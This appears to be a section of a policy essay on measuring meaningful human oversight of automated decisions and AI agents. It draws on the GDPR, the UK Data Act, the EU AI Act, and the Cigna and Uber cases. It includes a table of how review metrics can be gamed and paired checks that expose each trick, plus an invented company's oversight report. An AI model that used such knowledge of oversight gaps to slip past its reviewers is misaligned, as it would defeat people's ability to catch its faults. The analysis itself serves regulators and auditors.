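European guidance on Article 22 focuses more on who reviews a decision than on how they review it. As Metikoš summarises it, human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee could meet that description and still approve each decision in two seconds. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the required level of involvement remains unclear, and that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a person made a decision. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 covers decisions that are largely but not solely automated, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025).

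In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and leaves a government minister to specify what counts as meaningful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the Act permits most such decisions by default unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the people affected and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Critics say the Act encourages token human involvement.

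Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by making overseers aware of automation bias. The Act, adopted in 2024, originally applied this requirement to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them, so the date in force may have changed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that a company can comply with Article 14 and still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR.

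None of these laws sets a minimum review time, a sampling rate or an audit interval for human review. The AI Act comes closest to a numerical standard by requiring two people to separately confirm most matches from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Uber also had two reviewers, but this did not satisfy the court.

Many laws instead let people ask for a human review afterwards. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 19 policies on solely automated decisions and found that 12 include this right. The right helps only those who ask, so at the 5% appeal rate Cigna expected, 15,000 of 300,000 rejected claims would be reviewed again.

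Most of an agent's actions, such as opening a file or deploying the online shop's code, fall outside Article 22 because they are not decisions about a person. Closing a seller's account probably would be such a decision, and the shop's agent might take forty actions to reach it. For this legal question, the shop should report review time per decision as well as per action.

### Whether to require approvals

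One argument for legal minimums is that outsiders can check review times, and that very short ones are strong evidence that nobody examined the case. Short times are evidence of this only if the necessary checks take longer. The Cigna figures meet that condition, because no doctor can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a developer may need only two seconds to refuse a command that plainly deletes every customer record.

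Outsiders can use payroll records and a count of decisions to calculate an upper limit on average review time per decision. Active review time is harder for them to check because the company's own software records it.

Required reviews can also change what a company does, even if reviewers never catch a mistake. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to its list would let it reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. If the law had required an ordinary review for each of these denials, paying the claims would probably have cost Cigna less. Similarly, requiring approval for an agent's riskiest actions would give a company a reason to have the agent take fewer of them.

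In February 2026, Anthropic argued against rules that require people to approve every action an AI agent takes. Such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", it wrote, as quoted by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic thinks the focus should be on whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene effectively. Cursor's Gomes and McPeak also warn that frequent prompts make people stop reading carefully. Both companies sell agents that work faster with fewer interruptions.

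The usage data behind Anthropic's advice show how people supervise agents, but not how many faulty actions they catch. In its later experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is better evidence that approvals can be ineffective. That is a good reason not to require approval for every action, but a rule could require it only for actions that are hard to undo. For the shop, review would then take 80 minutes a day instead of 167 hours.

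Anthropic's alternative is also harder to verify. On paper, for example, Uber's risk team was in a position to intervene. To test whether people can intervene in practice, a regulator could have them supervise a test agent and see whether they stop it in time. It could also require companies to report what share of irreversible actions their reviews cover and what share of deliberately planted errors their reviewers catch. Regulators would learn more from these requirements than from a minimum review time, and companies could still choose how to organise their reviews.

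### Gaming the measures

Once a measure becomes a target, people can improve the number without improving the review. The table pairs each measure with another that would expose the most obvious way to game it.

| Measure | How to make it look better | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Leave requests open before approving them | Detection rate for seeded errors |
| Coverage | Add easy, harmless actions to the sample | Coverage of high-risk actions alone |
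| Attention per action | Bundle many actions and count them as one | Number of operations in an independent log |
| Audit interval | Replace large audits with frequent tiny ones | Time from a fault's first occurrence to its discovery |
| Detection rate | Plant obvious errors | Share of real incidents that reviewers had approved |
| Rejection rate | Refuse harmless actions | False alarm rate |

Suppose the shop requires at least one minute per review. A reviewer can open a request, answer an email and approve the request after 61 seconds. If her average review time rises from 20 seconds to 61 but she still catches 40% of seeded errors, the rule hasn't improved her reviews. Her review times may also show that she is just waiting for the minute to pass, because genuine reviews vary in length and hers cluster just above the minimum.

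Coverage is just as easy to raise. If reviewers examine 50 of 1,000 actions, they can raise coverage from 5% to 20% by clicking through another 150 in which the agent only opened a file. Coverage reported separately for high-risk actions would not change.

Bundling can hide very short reviews. If Cigna had counted each batch as one item, the former doctor's 50 rejections in ten seconds would have appeared as a single ten-second review. Similarly, an agent's script can take many actions that are counted as one. Comparing the count with records from the payment provider or operating system would reveal how much the agent did.

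The paired measures can also be gamed. A manager whose bonus depends on the detection rate has a reason to choose easy seeded errors, so someone outside the team should choose them. A high rejection rate is a poor target because, if the agent is usually right, reviewers who overrule it to meet a quota will make the results worse. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) points out that people struggle to contribute meaningfully when a system is expected to outperform them.

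Companies may also avoid recording review time because the records could be used against them. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases, and reporters later used them to help show how little review took place. In Amsterdam, however, the lack of evidence counted against Uber. A regulator that wants accurate figures should require a record of each review and count any action without one as unreviewed, much as auditors treat a payment with lost documents as a deviation.

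### A reporting template

The following report is for Marlow Parcels, an invented delivery company whose AI agents schedule deliveries, pay compensation and propose suspending couriers. It covers July to September 2026. People review suspensions and other high-risk actions before they take effect, and a random sample of the rest afterwards. The counts of actions and reviews exclude seeded errors.

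| | Courier suspensions | Other high-risk actions | Everything else | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 120 | 1,480 | 198,400 | 200,000 |
| Human reviews | 120 | 1,480 | 600 | 2,200 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Mean review time | 10 min | 90 s | 60 s | 110 s |
| Median review time | 8 min | 70 s | 45 s | 65 s |
| Fastest tenth of reviews | under 3 min | under 15 s | under 10 s | under 14 s |
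| Attention per action | 10 min | 90 s | 0.18 s | 1.2 s |
| Actions refused or found faulty | 18 | 44 | 3 | 65 |
| Seeded errors caught | 5 of 6 | 30 of 40 | 16 of 20 | – |
| Detection rate (95% interval) | 44–97% | 60–86% | 58–92% | – |

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Definitions | An action is one tool call, including calls by subagents. Review time excludes pauses longer than 90 seconds. |
| Total review time | 67 hours (55 with a 45-second cut-off, 78 with a five-minute one) |
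| AI review | An AI reviewer checked 14,000 actions (7%). The human figures do not include these checks. |
| Suspensions | Reviewers heard from 114 of the 120 couriers before deciding. |
| Other high-risk actions | A second check found that 33 of the 44 refusals were correct and 11 were false alarms. Reviewers probably missed about 11 faulty actions (range 5 to 22). |
| Error rate for everything else | About 0.6%, and below 1.6% at 95% confidence, assuming a detection rate of 80% |
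| Audit interval | Seven days or 15,000 actions, whichever came first |
| Detection delay | Two recurring faults, discovered after 6 and 19 days |
| Changes to the agents | New model on 12 August. Two of the three faults in the random sample came after it. |

Marlow's human review time averages 1.2 seconds per action, the same as Cigna's, but its reviewers spend ten minutes on each suspension. A regulator could also question several findings in the report. Six couriers had no chance to respond, and six seeded errors are too few to show whether reviewers can recognise an unfair suspension. The random sample suggests there were about 1,240 faults among the routine actions in three months, and people reviewed almost none of them. One recurring fault lasted 19 days, during which the agents took about 41,000 actions.
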